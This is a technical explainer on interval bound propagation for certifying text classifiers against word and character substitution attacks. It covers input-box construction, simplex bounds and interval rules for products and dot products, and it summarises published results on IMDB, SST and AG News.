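# Interval bound propagation through multiplication, softmax, LSTM and attention layers in text models

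## What interval bounds prove about a text classifier

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that a neural network's prediction stays correct when someone alters the input within stated limits. The method finds an interval bound for every number the network computes, which is a lower and an upper limit that hold for every permitted input. The bounds on the final numbers limit how much an attacker can change the network's output. Researchers first used IBP on image classifiers in 2018. A year later, two groups applied it to text classifiers, which assign a piece of writing to a category, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

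### A review with too many variants to check

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained a classifier on IMDB film reviews and searched for word swaps that would fool it. The classifier correctly labelled one review, which begins "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie", as positive with 100% confidence. The altered version replaces "shines" with "stars", "beautiful" with "handsome" and "now" with "currently", and changes about a dozen other words. The classifier labelled this version incorrectly.

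A single harmful variant shows that a classifier is fragile on a review, but showing that a review has no harmful variant takes far more work. At each position the attacker may use any word from a substitution set, which holds the original word and a handful of similar ones, so the number of variants is the product of the set sizes. If 33 words of a review have nine options each, the review has 9³³ variants, or about 3 × 10³¹. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ variants per IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A computer that classified a billion variants a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

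Short inputs with few possible substitutions are easier to check. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) take the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." and allow up to three characters to be replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard. That gives 2,951 variants, few enough for a program to try them all.

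For longer texts, the usual substitute is a heuristic search, which tries promising variants and skips the rest. Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 variants at a time and alters and recombines them over 40 rounds. If the search finds no harmful variant, one may still exist among those it skipped. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from images. A standard gradient-based search of 200 steps, restarted ten times from random points, failed to change a network's prediction for a picture of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same permitted size that turned the prediction into a two.

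### Robust, attack and certified accuracy

A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. For a review x with correct label y, the worst-case loss is the largest loss over everything the attacker may do:

worst-case loss = max loss(x′, y), over all permitted variants x′ of x

The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A classifier is robust on a review exactly when its worst-case zero-one loss there is 0, meaning that it classifies the review correctly under every permitted change. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples on which the classifier is robust.

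Nobody can compute robust accuracy directly for inputs with 10³¹ variants, but two measurable quantities enclose it. Attack accuracy is the share of test examples still correct after a search for harmful changes. It can only err upwards, because the search may miss something. Certified accuracy is the share of examples for which someone has a proof of correctness under every permitted change, and it can only err downwards, because a proof attempt may fail on an example that is in fact robust. Hence

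certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

(Names vary between papers. Huang and colleagues write "oracle accuracy" for the result of exhaustive checking and "IBP-verified accuracy" for certified accuracy.)

The enclosure can be very narrow or so wide that it is nearly useless. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on adversarial images found by search. Its attack accuracy was 98.97% when each pixel could shift by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A current verification program could not prove any of the first ten images robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds, so the paper lists the classifier's certified accuracy as roughly zero. A network of the same design whose training included an IBP term reached 98.55% attack accuracy and 98.53% certified accuracy. These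 figures determine the second network's robust accuracy almost exactly, but the first network's remains almost unknown. A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, because the network may only be hard to verify.

### Sound but incomplete

IBP avoids enumerating the 10³¹ variants of a review by giving up exactness. It computes an interval that is certain to contain the loss of every variant, but also contains other values, so it doesn't give the exact largest loss. If even the upper end of the interval corresponds to a correct prediction, this proves that the classifier is correct on every variant.

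A bound of this kind is sound, meaning that no permitted input can violate it. The method is incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a true claim. The larger set also contains values that no real variant produces, and if one of those corresponds to an error, the proof fails even though the classifier may be robust. A bound is tight if it is close to the true extreme and loose if it is far from it. A failed proof doesn't show whether a harmful variant exists or the bound is just too loose.

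Complete methods always settle the question given enough time, but they can be too slow to use. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, note that checking robustness is NP-complete even for plain feedforward networks built with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Gowal and colleagues ran a complete solver on their moderately sized image networks, with a limit of ten minutes per image, but it was too slow for their largest network, so they used IBP alone there.

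### Two numbers at every node

A neural network is a computation graph in which each node computes one number from the numbers at earlier nodes. An ordinary forward pass goes through the graph from input to output and stores one value at each node. IBP goes through it in the same order but stores two values at each node, a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

The input nodes are the coordinates of the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Each coordinate's interval runs from its smallest to its largest value across the words in the substitution set. At every later node, a rule computes an interval from the intervals of the node's inputs. This interval must contain every result the node can produce from inputs within their intervals.

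Applying that condition to each node in order shows that IBP is sound. The input intervals contain every permitted input. If the intervals at all earlier nodes contain every value that can occur there, the rule guarantees the same for the next node, and so on to the output. Suppose a sentiment classifier predicts "positive" whenever its single output is above zero, and IBP returns the output interval [0.3, 2.1]. Then every permitted variant of the review gets the label "positive". An interval of [−0.4, 2.1] would not show whether they all do.

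Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole computation takes about as much work as two ordinary forward passes. This does not depend on how many variants the intervals cover, so 10²⁷¹ variants take no longer to propagate than a thousand.

### Affine layers and monotone functions

Two rules are enough for many networks. An affine function multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and then adds a constant, the bias:

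z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Let each input xⱼ range over [lⱼ, uⱼ]. It is convenient to describe the interval by its centre cⱼ = (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 and its radius rⱼ = (uⱼ − lⱼ)/2. Every permitted xⱼ then equals cⱼ + dⱼ, where the deviation dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Substituting this into the formula separates a constant part from a part that varies:

z = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ + b) + (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)

The term wⱼdⱼ is never larger than |wⱼ|rⱼ. It reaches that value when dⱼ = rⱼ if the weight is positive, and when dⱼ = −rⱼ if the weight is negative. If the inputs can move independently, all the terms can reach their largest values together, and likewise their smallest. So z has

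centre w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ + b and radius |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ

and its interval runs from centre minus radius to centre plus radius.

Suppose a linear layer has weights (2, −1), bias 0.5, and inputs in [0, 1] and [1, 3]. The input centres are 0.5 and 2, and the radii are 0.5 and 1. The output's centre is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 and its radius is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, which gives the interval [−2.5, 1.5]. Inputs 0 and 3 produce the lower end, and inputs 1 and 1 produce the upper end.

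For a whole layer with weight matrix W, the rule multiplies the centres by W and the radii by |W|, the matrix of absolute values. Gowal and colleagues prefer this form because working directly with lower and upper limits takes four matrix multiplications instead of two.

A monotone function takes its smallest and largest values on an interval at the endpoints. If σ never decreases, it maps [l, u] to the output interval [σ(l), σ(u)]. If it never increases, the output interval is [σ(u), σ(l)]. ReLU, the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) and tanh (a similar curve from −1 to 1) never decrease, so two evaluations suffice for each. Applied to [−2.5, 1.5], ReLU gives [0, 1.5] and the sigmoid gives about [0.08, 0.82].

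### The dependency problem

Taken alone, each rule returns the tightest possible interval, provided that its inputs can take every combination of values within their limits. A set in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval independently of the others is called a box. The values inside a network rarely fill a box, because they come from the same input and vary together.

Interval arithmetic loses the link between quantities computed from the same input, so its bounds become loose. This is called the dependency problem. For example, x − x is always 0, but for x in [1, 2], interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns [1 − 2, 2 − 1] = [−1, 1].

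The same thing happens in networks. Suppose that two nodes compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) from an input x in [1, 2], and that the output is h₁ − h₂. Since x − 1 is never negative here, the output is x − (x − 1) = 1 for every permitted x. IBP finds [1, 2] for h₁ and [0, 1] for h₂, which are exact, and then [0, 2] for the output. If the network predicts "positive" for outputs above 0.5, it predicts "positive" for every permitted input, but IBP cannot prove this because the box includes the combination h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, which would give an output of 0. No value of x produces that combination, because h₁ is 1 only when x is 1, and then h₂ is 0.

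In a text classifier, a single word affects many nodes in the same layer, and later layers add, subtract and compare the results, so the values being combined usually share inputs. Each layer also starts from intervals that may already be too wide, and the excess width carries forward. Melis and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that the error of IBP bounds grows with the depth of the network. If a network was trained without regard to verification, the final interval is often too wide to prove anything, so most uses of IBP include the bound in training.

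### From images to text

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. The 2018 work on images used it in several ways. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, first applied the affine and monotone rules, then used the resulting intervals to tighten their main bound. That bound came from duality, an optimisation technique that turns a hard maximisation into a family of upper limits. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, used abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing programs by tracking sets of possible values, and offered several ways of propagating such sets that trade precision against speed. Gowal and colleagues then showed that intervals alone could be used to train large verified image classifiers. Training methods for image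 networks still build on the idea; the 2026 method of Melis and colleagues combines an IBP bound with examples found by attack.

The image networks in this work consisted mostly of affine layers, including convolutions, and monotone functions applied to each number separately. Intervals also suit pixels well because a pixel can vary continuously around its original value, whereas a word can only be replaced by another word.

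Common text models contain operations that fit neither rule. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a text word by word and carries a running state. At each step it multiplies the state by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the state to keep. The state and the gates both depend on the words, so both factors are uncertain, but the affine rule requires one of them to be a fixed weight. An attention layer combines information from different words according to their relevance, which it often scores with a dot product, a sum of products in which both factors may again be uncertain. It then applies softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each weight depends on all the scores, so the rule for monotone functions of a single number does not cover it. Gowal and colleagues did not need a softmax rule because they computed their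 bounds on the logits, the raw class scores before any softmax.

Two papers brought IBP to text in 2019. Huang and colleagues allowed a limited number of word or character substitutions and worked with convolutional classifiers, so they could use the existing rules once they had a suitable description of the altered inputs. Jia and colleagues let every word change at once and wanted bounds for LSTMs and attention as well, so they had to derive new rules for multiplication and softmax.

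## Turning word substitutions into input intervals

IBP starts from intervals on the input, so a list of permitted word swaps has to become a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate of every word vector. The first step is to choose the words an attacker may use at each position, and the second is to enclose their vectors in a set that interval arithmetic can handle. The enclosure needs care because the intervals at every later layer depend on it.

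### Choosing the substitutes

Jia and colleagues adapted their substitution sets from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The candidates for a word are those of its eight nearest neighbours in a space of counter-fitted vectors that lie within a fixed distance of it. In ordinary word vectors, opposites such as "good" and "bad" often lie close together because they occur in similar sentences. Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

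A language model then removes candidates that don't suit the context. It computes the log-probability of the word together with the six words on either side, before and after the swap, and a candidate stays if the log-probability falls by no more than 5. Jia and colleagues applied this filter only at test time. In training, the classifier had to be robust to all the candidates, so it could not overfit to one language model's scores.

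Jia and colleagues also compute each word's set of allowed substitutions only once, from the original text. In the original attack, the attacker swaps one word at a time and looks up new neighbours from the altered text, so a word can end up far from the original after several swaps, and one swap can affect which others are allowed. Computing the sets once makes the choices at different positions independent, so the permitted texts are much easier to describe.

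A simpler defence would give each word and its neighbours the same vector, which would stop swaps from affecting the classifier but also force words with opposite meanings to share a vector. If "good" shares a vector with one neighbour, it must also share it with that neighbour's neighbours, and so on. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

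Another 24,389 words have no neighbours, so the attacker cannot change them. Words outside the vocabulary have no substitutes either, and Jia and colleagues deleted them from the IMDB reviews because a classifier could reach a high certified accuracy by relying on them. A classifier can still gain some certified accuracy by relying on the words in the vocabulary that have no neighbours.

### The smallest box around the word vectors

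Let S be the substitution set at some position, and let φ(w) be the vector that the network uses for word w. The interval for coordinate j runs from

lⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ to uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all words w in S

These intervals form the smallest box that contains all the vectors in the set. The attacker chooses each word independently, so using a separate box for each position adds no looseness. The looseness comes from treating the coordinates within each word vector as independent, when one choice of word determines them all.

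Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Each coordinate ranges over [0, 2], so the box also contains (0, 2), which takes its first coordinate from one word and its second from another. If a node in the next layer subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the result is 0 for all three words, but the affine rule gives [−2, 2]. The dependency problem therefore arises even before the network does any computation.

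A convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the vectors, would fit better. In this example it is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), on which the difference is always 0. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) uses convex hulls to generate adversarial examples for training. However, IBP needs an interval for each number, so a hull has to become a box at some point, and a designer can choose where.

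### A learned layer before the box

Jia and colleagues moved the box back by one layer. They started from GloVe vectors, a widely used set of pre-trained word vectors, here with 300 coordinates. A learned affine layer followed by ReLU transforms each one:

φ(w) = ReLU(A v(w) + a)

where v(w) is the GloVe vector and training sets the weights A and a. They compute φ(w) for every word in the substitution set and only then take the minimum and maximum of each coordinate.

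In the example with three words, suppose the layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2). The transformed vectors are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The box around them, with intervals [0, 0] and [0, 2], shrinks to a line segment and contains no mixed points. Taking the box first and propagating it through the layer would give [0, 2] for both coordinates.

This works only while the network processes each word separately. A review with 33 changeable words and nine options for each then needs 297 evaluations of the layer. Once a layer combines neighbouring words, the numbers of options for those words multiply, and the analysis has to switch to intervals.

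The learned layer can also make the box fit better, because training with the IBP bound favors weights that arrange each group of similar words so that a box encloses them with little empty space.

Jia and colleagues tested the layer's importance with a convolutional network on IMDB. In one version, they used the GloVe vectors directly. In another, they kept the learned layer but took the box around the GloVe vectors and propagated it through the layer. Neither version got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set. The same kind of network reached 72.5% on 1,000 development reviews when they took the box after the layer. The version that propagated the box had the same learned layer, so the gain came from the placement of the box, not from extra weights.

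For each word with neighbours, they also divided the width of its box in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation across the vocabulary, then averaged the results. Training with the IBP bound gave 78.2% of these words a narrower box than they had with GloVe vectors. Normal training of the same network did so for 54.5%, which is not far from what chance would give. These percentages don't measure how much the boxes shrank.

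### A limit on the number of substitutions

Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who may change at most δ words or characters. Any position might change, so every position needs an interval wide enough for its substitutes. The resulting box fits this attacker poorly because it includes texts in which all the positions have changed at once.

They used a different shape. Let x₀ be the original sentence, written as one long vector that joins the vectors of all its symbols. Let p₁, …, p_M be all the sentences that differ from x₀ by one permitted substitution. For δ = 1, the convex hull of x₀ and these M sentences contains everything the attacker can produce. For larger δ, Huang and colleagues stretch the hull away from x₀ by a factor of δ, so its vertices are x₀ and the points

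vₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀), for m = 1, …, M

They call this shape a simplex, the general name for triangles, tetrahedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions.

To see why it contains every permitted sentence, take a sentence x with k substitutions at different positions, where k is at most δ. Each substitution changes a separate part of the long vector, so the changes add up. If p₁, …, pₖ are the sentences that make these substitutions one at a time, then

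x = x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + … + (pₖ − x₀) = (1 − k/δ)x₀ + (1/δ)v₁ + … + (1/δ)vₖ

The weights on the right are nonnegative and sum to 1, so x is a weighted average of the vertices and therefore lies in the simplex.

The simplex gives tighter bounds than a box for a node that combines many positions, and looser bounds for a node that depends on few. Suppose that a sentence has three words, each represented by one number, and that every substitution changes a 0 to a 1. With δ = 2, the vertices of the simplex are (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). A node that adds the three numbers can reach at most 2, which is the limit the simplex gives. The box gives 3 because it allows three substitutions. For a node that depends only on the first word, the box gives the correct limit of 1, but the simplex gives 2 because its vertices lie further out than any real sentence.

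The first layer's output bounds can be computed directly from the simplex, without first enclosing it in a box. An affine function's value at any point in the simplex is a weighted average of its values at the vertices, so its largest and smallest values occur at vertices. A monotone activation such as ReLU preserves the order of these values. The bounds on each first-layer output are therefore the smallest and largest values it takes across the vertices. Ordinary interval rules apply from the second layer onward.

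The first layer has to process every vertex, which adds computation to standard IBP. Huang and colleagues' film-review sentences had at most 206 possible single-character substitutions each, which is manageable. Allowing three changes produced up to 1,436,026 variants of a sentence, but the simplex still had only one vertex for each single substitution.

### Checking the bounds by exhaustive search

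Huang and colleagues tested the method on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with two classes, and on news texts from AG News, with four. Their networks had one convolutional layer, a ReLU, an average over positions and one to three further layers. The attacker could replace a word with any synonym of the same part of speech from a paraphrase database. Each character had only one possible replacement, an adjacent key on an American keyboard.

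They measured accuracy on the original texts, under an attack called HotFlip, by IBP verification and by exhaustive search. HotFlip uses the network's gradients to find promising swaps. Exhaustive search was feasible only for small δ.

They compared IBP training with normal training and two common defences. Data augmentation adds randomly altered sentences to the training data, and adversarial training adds the harmful ones that HotFlip finds. The table gives the percentage of test examples each network classified correctly, with one column for each kind of training.

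| Test | Normal | Data augmentation | Adversarial | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, original texts | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| SST characters, HotFlip, δ = 3 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| SST characters, exhaustive search, δ = 3 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST words, original texts | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| SST words, HotFlip, δ = 3 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| SST words, exhaustive search, δ = 3 | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
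| AG News characters, original texts | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
| AG News characters, HotFlip, δ = 2 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| AG News characters, exhaustive search, δ = 2 | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

On SST characters, adversarial training gives 74.9% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, slightly more than the 73.1% from IBP training. Under exhaustive search, accuracy falls to 25.8% with adversarial training but stays at 73.1% with IBP training. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist HotFlip, but about half the test sentences had harmful variants that HotFlip missed. In one such case from the paper, changing one letter to turn "seen" into "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times" switched the prediction from negative to positive.

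The difference is much smaller for words, where exhaustive search gives 74.6% for adversarial training and 76.5% for IBP training. No SST sentence had more than 5,136 word-level variants, so a heuristic search had fewer variants to miss. Compared with normal training, IBP training also lowered accuracy on the original texts, by amounts ranging from 1.9 percentage points on AG News to 5.6 on SST characters.

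For networks trained in other ways, the IBP bounds were very loose. Huang and colleagues suspected that the vectors of synonyms were too far apart, making the simplex large. They repeated the word experiments with counter-fitted vectors as the network's input, whereas Jia and colleagues used such vectors only to choose substitutes. The number of examples that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for a normally trained network and a single substitution. Accuracy under attack and under exhaustive search also improved, but accuracy on the original texts fell slightly. These results support their explanation, though they expected the bounds to loosen again in deeper networks and tested no recurrent or attention layers.

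### What the substitution sets leave out

A certificate covers only the words in the substitution sets, but a real attacker can use others. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) repeats the objection. Both papers still define robustness with the same kind of nearest-neighbour sets, and the 2025 paper keeps the limit of eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. No one seems to have found a better definition that is as easy to compute with.

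The sets also contain words that change the meaning. Jia and colleagues print altered reviews in which "badly written" becomes "desperately written" and "the latest mall fashions" becomes "the last mall fashions". To be certified, a classifier must give all such variants the same label, even where a human reader would hesitate. The enclosing shapes also add points that correspond to no text. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between regions of vector space and actual sentences the embedding gap, and proposes measuring how well verified regions generalise to automatically generated variants of a sentence.

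The box and the simplex also assume that the text keeps its length. If an attacker deletes one character, the input becomes one position shorter and every later character moves by one position, so almost the whole input can change. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions for future work.

### Certificates for insertions and deletions

The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives a deterministic certificate for all texts within a given distance of the input. Earlier deterministic methods covered replacements and a few special cases, such as removing very common words or duplicating a word.

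Their method, LipsLev, bounds how much each edit can change the output and uses no intervals. The margin is the correct class's logit minus another class's logit. The method finds a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that one edit cannot change the margin by more than G. If the margin is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits leave it at 0.5 or more, so the prediction stands. Three edits might reverse it. To find how many edits the certificate covers, the method divides the margin for each competing class by that class's G, rounds down, and takes the smallest result.

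To find G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute a constant for each layer and multiply the constants together. The layers inside the network operate on vectors rather than characters, so this requires a distance between sequences of vectors. They use the ERP distance, which works like the Levenshtein distance except that inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them. During training they divide each layer's output by its constant, so that G is at most 1 for the whole network. Computing a certificate then takes one forward pass.

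On AG News, the method certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two, for a network that classified 74.80% of the original texts correctly. Exhaustive search put the exact robust accuracy for one edit at 62.07%, so the method failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. Certification took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive search.

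The paper also adapts the IBP method of Huang and colleagues to one insertion, deletion or replacement, by passing every variant through the network's early layers and then computing a box that contains all the outputs. This certified 29.10% on the same AG News network and took as long as exhaustive search. It did better than LipsLev on some other networks, including one trained on IMDB, where it certified 61.50% against 31.37% for LipsLev, even though none of these networks had IBP training. The main advantages of LipsLev are its speed and its ability to handle two or more edits.

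The method substantially reduces ordinary accuracy. On SST, networks with normal training classified 86% to 89% of validation sentences correctly, compared with 63% to 67% for networks with the constraint on G. The method also applies only to character-level convolutional networks. Most current language models group characters into tokens, so one edit can change several tokens. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant.

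Randomised methods avoid these restrictions by giving up certainty. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) randomly deletes tokens from many copies of a text, classifies each copy and combines the predictions by vote. Two texts that differ by a few edits share most of their tokens, so they often produce identical shortened copies, and their vote counts cannot differ much. The resulting certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, but it holds only with a chosen high probability because it uses a sample of the possible deletions.

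## Bounding products and dot products

LSTM gates and attention scores involve products in which both factors have intervals, whereas the affine rule needs a fixed weight for one of them. To see what changes, write each factor as a centre plus a deviation, x = c + d and y = c′ + d′. Then

xy = cc′ + cd′ + c′d + dd′

If x is a fixed weight, d is zero and the product reduces to cc′ + cd′, which is linear in the remaining deviation d′. If both factors vary, the product also contains the term dd′, in which the two deviations multiply each other. Raising x then raises the product if y is positive and lowers it if y is negative. The affine rule doesn't cover the dd′ term or this dependence on the sign of y.

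### The four-corner rule

Let x range over [l, u] and y over [l′, u′], independently of each other. The permitted pairs (x, y) fill a rectangle. Start from any pair in it and hold y fixed. The product is now a linear function of x, so moving x to one of its two ends makes the product larger or leaves it unchanged. Then hold x at that end and move y to one of its own ends in the same way. The pair is now at a corner of the rectangle, and its product is at least as large as at the start. The largest product therefore occurs at a corner, and the same argument with the directions reversed covers the smallest. The interval for xy runs from

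min(ll′, lu′, ul′, uu′) to max(ll′, lu′, ul′, uu′)

To bound a product, Jia and colleagues multiply each endpoint of one factor by each endpoint of the other and take the smallest and largest of the four results. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the interval is [−4, 8]. The lower bound comes from multiplying −1, the lower limit of one factor, by 4, the upper limit of the other. If the factors are independent, all four pairs of endpoints can occur, so the interval is exact.

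Knowing the signs of the factors in advance reduces computation. If neither factor can be negative, the smallest product is ll′ and the largest is uu′, so two multiplications are enough. Nguyen (2010), in *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication*, lists another case that takes less computation. If one interval is symmetric about zero, the upper limit of the product is that interval's upper limit times the largest absolute value of the other factor, and the lower limit is the negative of that. For example, [−1, 2] times [−3, 3] gives [−6, 6].

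Computers round their results, so a strictly sound program has to round lower limits down and upper limits up. By Nguyen's count, this doubles the number of multiplications from four to eight. The code that Jia and colleagues released uses ordinary rounding and prints a warning only when a value falls outside its bounds by more than 0.00001. A certificate from such code could in principle be wrong if the output's lower limit is barely above zero.

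### Dot products and matrix products

A dot product is a sum of products, x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ. The four-corner rule gives an interval for each term, and adding the lower limits and the upper limits separately gives an interval for the sum.

The sum is exact if the coordinates can vary independently, because every term can then reach its largest value at the same time. Goldsztejn (2009), in *On the Exponentiation of Interval Matrices*, states the general principle that interval arithmetic gives the exact range of an expression in which each variable occurs only once. If variables repeat, the dependency problem returns. For x in [0, 1] and y in [1, 2], the vectors (x, x) and (y, −y) have the dot product xy − xy = 0, but the rule gives [−2, 2].

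Each entry of a matrix product is the dot product of a row and a column, so the same rule applies. Goldsztejn notes that if the entries of both matrices are independent, the result is the smallest box that contains every possible product matrix, although it also contains matrices that are not possible products. Like the box around a set of word vectors, it can therefore loosen the next layer's bounds even when every entry's interval is exact.

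To bound a dot product, a program has to take the minimum and maximum of each term before it adds the terms. Multiplying the matrices of lower and upper limits in all four combinations, then taking the smallest and largest result for each entry, isn't sound because different terms of a sum can reach their extremes at different combinations of limits. For example, if x₁ and x₂ range over [0, 1] and the other vector is fixed at (1, −1), the dot product x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], but all four combinations give 0.

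### Faster matrix products

Taking a minimum and a maximum for each term rules out the optimised library routines that make ordinary matrix multiplication fast. Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, avoided the problem by using centres and radii. In the expansion of xy above, the last three terms are at most |c|r′, |c′|r and rr′ in absolute value, where r and r′ are the radii. The product therefore lies in the interval with

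centre cc′ and radius |c|r′ + |c′|r + rr′

The same formula works for matrices, with matrix products in place of multiplications. Grouping the radius terms as (|c| + r)r′ + r|c′| leaves two matrix products for the radius and one for the centre. A rigorous program computes the centre twice, rounding down and then up, so it needs four matrix products in total.

The formula gives a somewhat loose interval because it lets each of the three terms take either sign independently. For example, if neither factor can be negative, the product is lowest when both deviations are negative. In that case dd′ is positive, but the formula counts it as negative. Rump proved that the resulting interval is at most 1.5 times as wide as the exact one, and that the same limit holds for dot products and matrix products. The factor is much smaller for narrow intervals, at most 1.05 if every radius is no more than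 a tenth of the absolute value of its centre.

Rump compared the method with two programs that handled each term separately. On one processor of a parallel computer of the time, the method multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 interval matrices in 16 seconds, while the faster of the two programs took 582 seconds. Part of the speedup came from avoiding sign tests and rounding-mode changes in the innermost loop, so code that ignores rounding would gain less.

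Nguyen's method gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. It splits each interval in one matrix into a part that is symmetric about zero and a part that doesn't cross zero. For example, [−1, 2] becomes [−1, 1] + [0, 1]. Both parts have multiplication rules that take little computation, and the whole method takes nine matrix products. The result is at most 1.18 times as wide as the exact interval. The table compares the three methods on single products with independent factors.

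| Factors | Four corners | Centre and radius | Splitting one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] × [0, 4] | [0, 8] | [−4, 8] | [0, 8] |
| [−1, 2] × [3, 4] | [−4, 8] | [−4.5, 8] | [−4, 8] |
| [−1, 2] × [−1, 2] | [−2, 4] | [−3.5, 4] | [−3, 4] |

In the first row, the centre-and-radius formula gives an interval that includes negative products, even though neither factor can be negative. This would be a problem if the network's next operation, such as a logarithm, required a positive input.

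These methods have become useful again in work that puts intervals on a network's weights as well as its activations. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) bound all the weights that training could produce if someone altered, removed or replaced part of the training data. Every affine layer and many steps of the gradient computation then multiply two uncertain matrices. They suggest Rump's or Nguyen's algorithm for these products and estimate that each interval operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one, which matches Nguyen's count for Rump's method.

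### How products widen intervals

The width of an interval is its upper limit minus its lower limit. To bound the width of a product, take any two permitted pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and split the difference between their products:

xy − x′y′ = x(y − y′) + y′(x − x′)

The difference y − y′ is at most the width of y's interval, and x − x′ is at most the width of x's. Since the width of the product's interval is the largest difference between two permitted products,

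width(xy) ≤ max|x| · width(y) + max|y| · width(x)

For [−1, 2] times [3, 4], the right-hand side is 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 14, and the actual width of the product is 12.

In an affine layer, the fixed weights determine how much each interval widens. In a product, the size of each factor determines how much the other's interval widens, so large activations can produce a wide interval from narrow ones. For example, multiplying [0, 0.1] by [0, 0.1] gives [0, 0.01]. Multiplying [10, 10.1] by [20, 20.1], which have the same widths, gives [200, 203.01], about 300 times as wide. An LSTM gate never exceeds 1, so it cannot amplify the width of the value it multiplies, though the gate's own uncertainty still adds to the width of the result.

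The width of a dot product's interval is the sum of the widths of its terms. If two vectors each have 100 coordinates in [0.9, 1], each term ranges over [0.81, 1] and the sum ranges over [81, 100], so inputs of width 0.1 produce an output of width 19. If the coordinates vary independently, the dot product can reach every value in that interval, so a better multiplication rule wouldn't tighten it, and only smaller activations or narrower inputs would reduce the width.

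Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues faced this kind of growth in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025). They searched for the largest box of weights within which a network keeps a required level of performance on an earlier task, and used IBP to check the box. They note that the bounds loosen as layers get wider, as well as when networks get deeper, and that weight intervals in the early layers contribute disproportionately to the output's interval. The early layers of a deep network may therefore get intervals so narrow that later updates can hardly change them.

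### Factors that share an input

The four-corner rule can be loose when the two factors depend on the same quantity. The simplest case is a number times itself. For x in [−1, 2], the corner products are 1, −2, −2 and 4, so the rule gives [−2, 4], but the true range of x² is [0, 4]. The −2 comes from setting one copy of x to −1 and the other to 2. A separate rule for squares avoids this. For x in [l, u], the upper limit of x² is the larger of l² and u². The lower limit is 0 if the interval contains zero, and the smaller of l² and u² otherwise.

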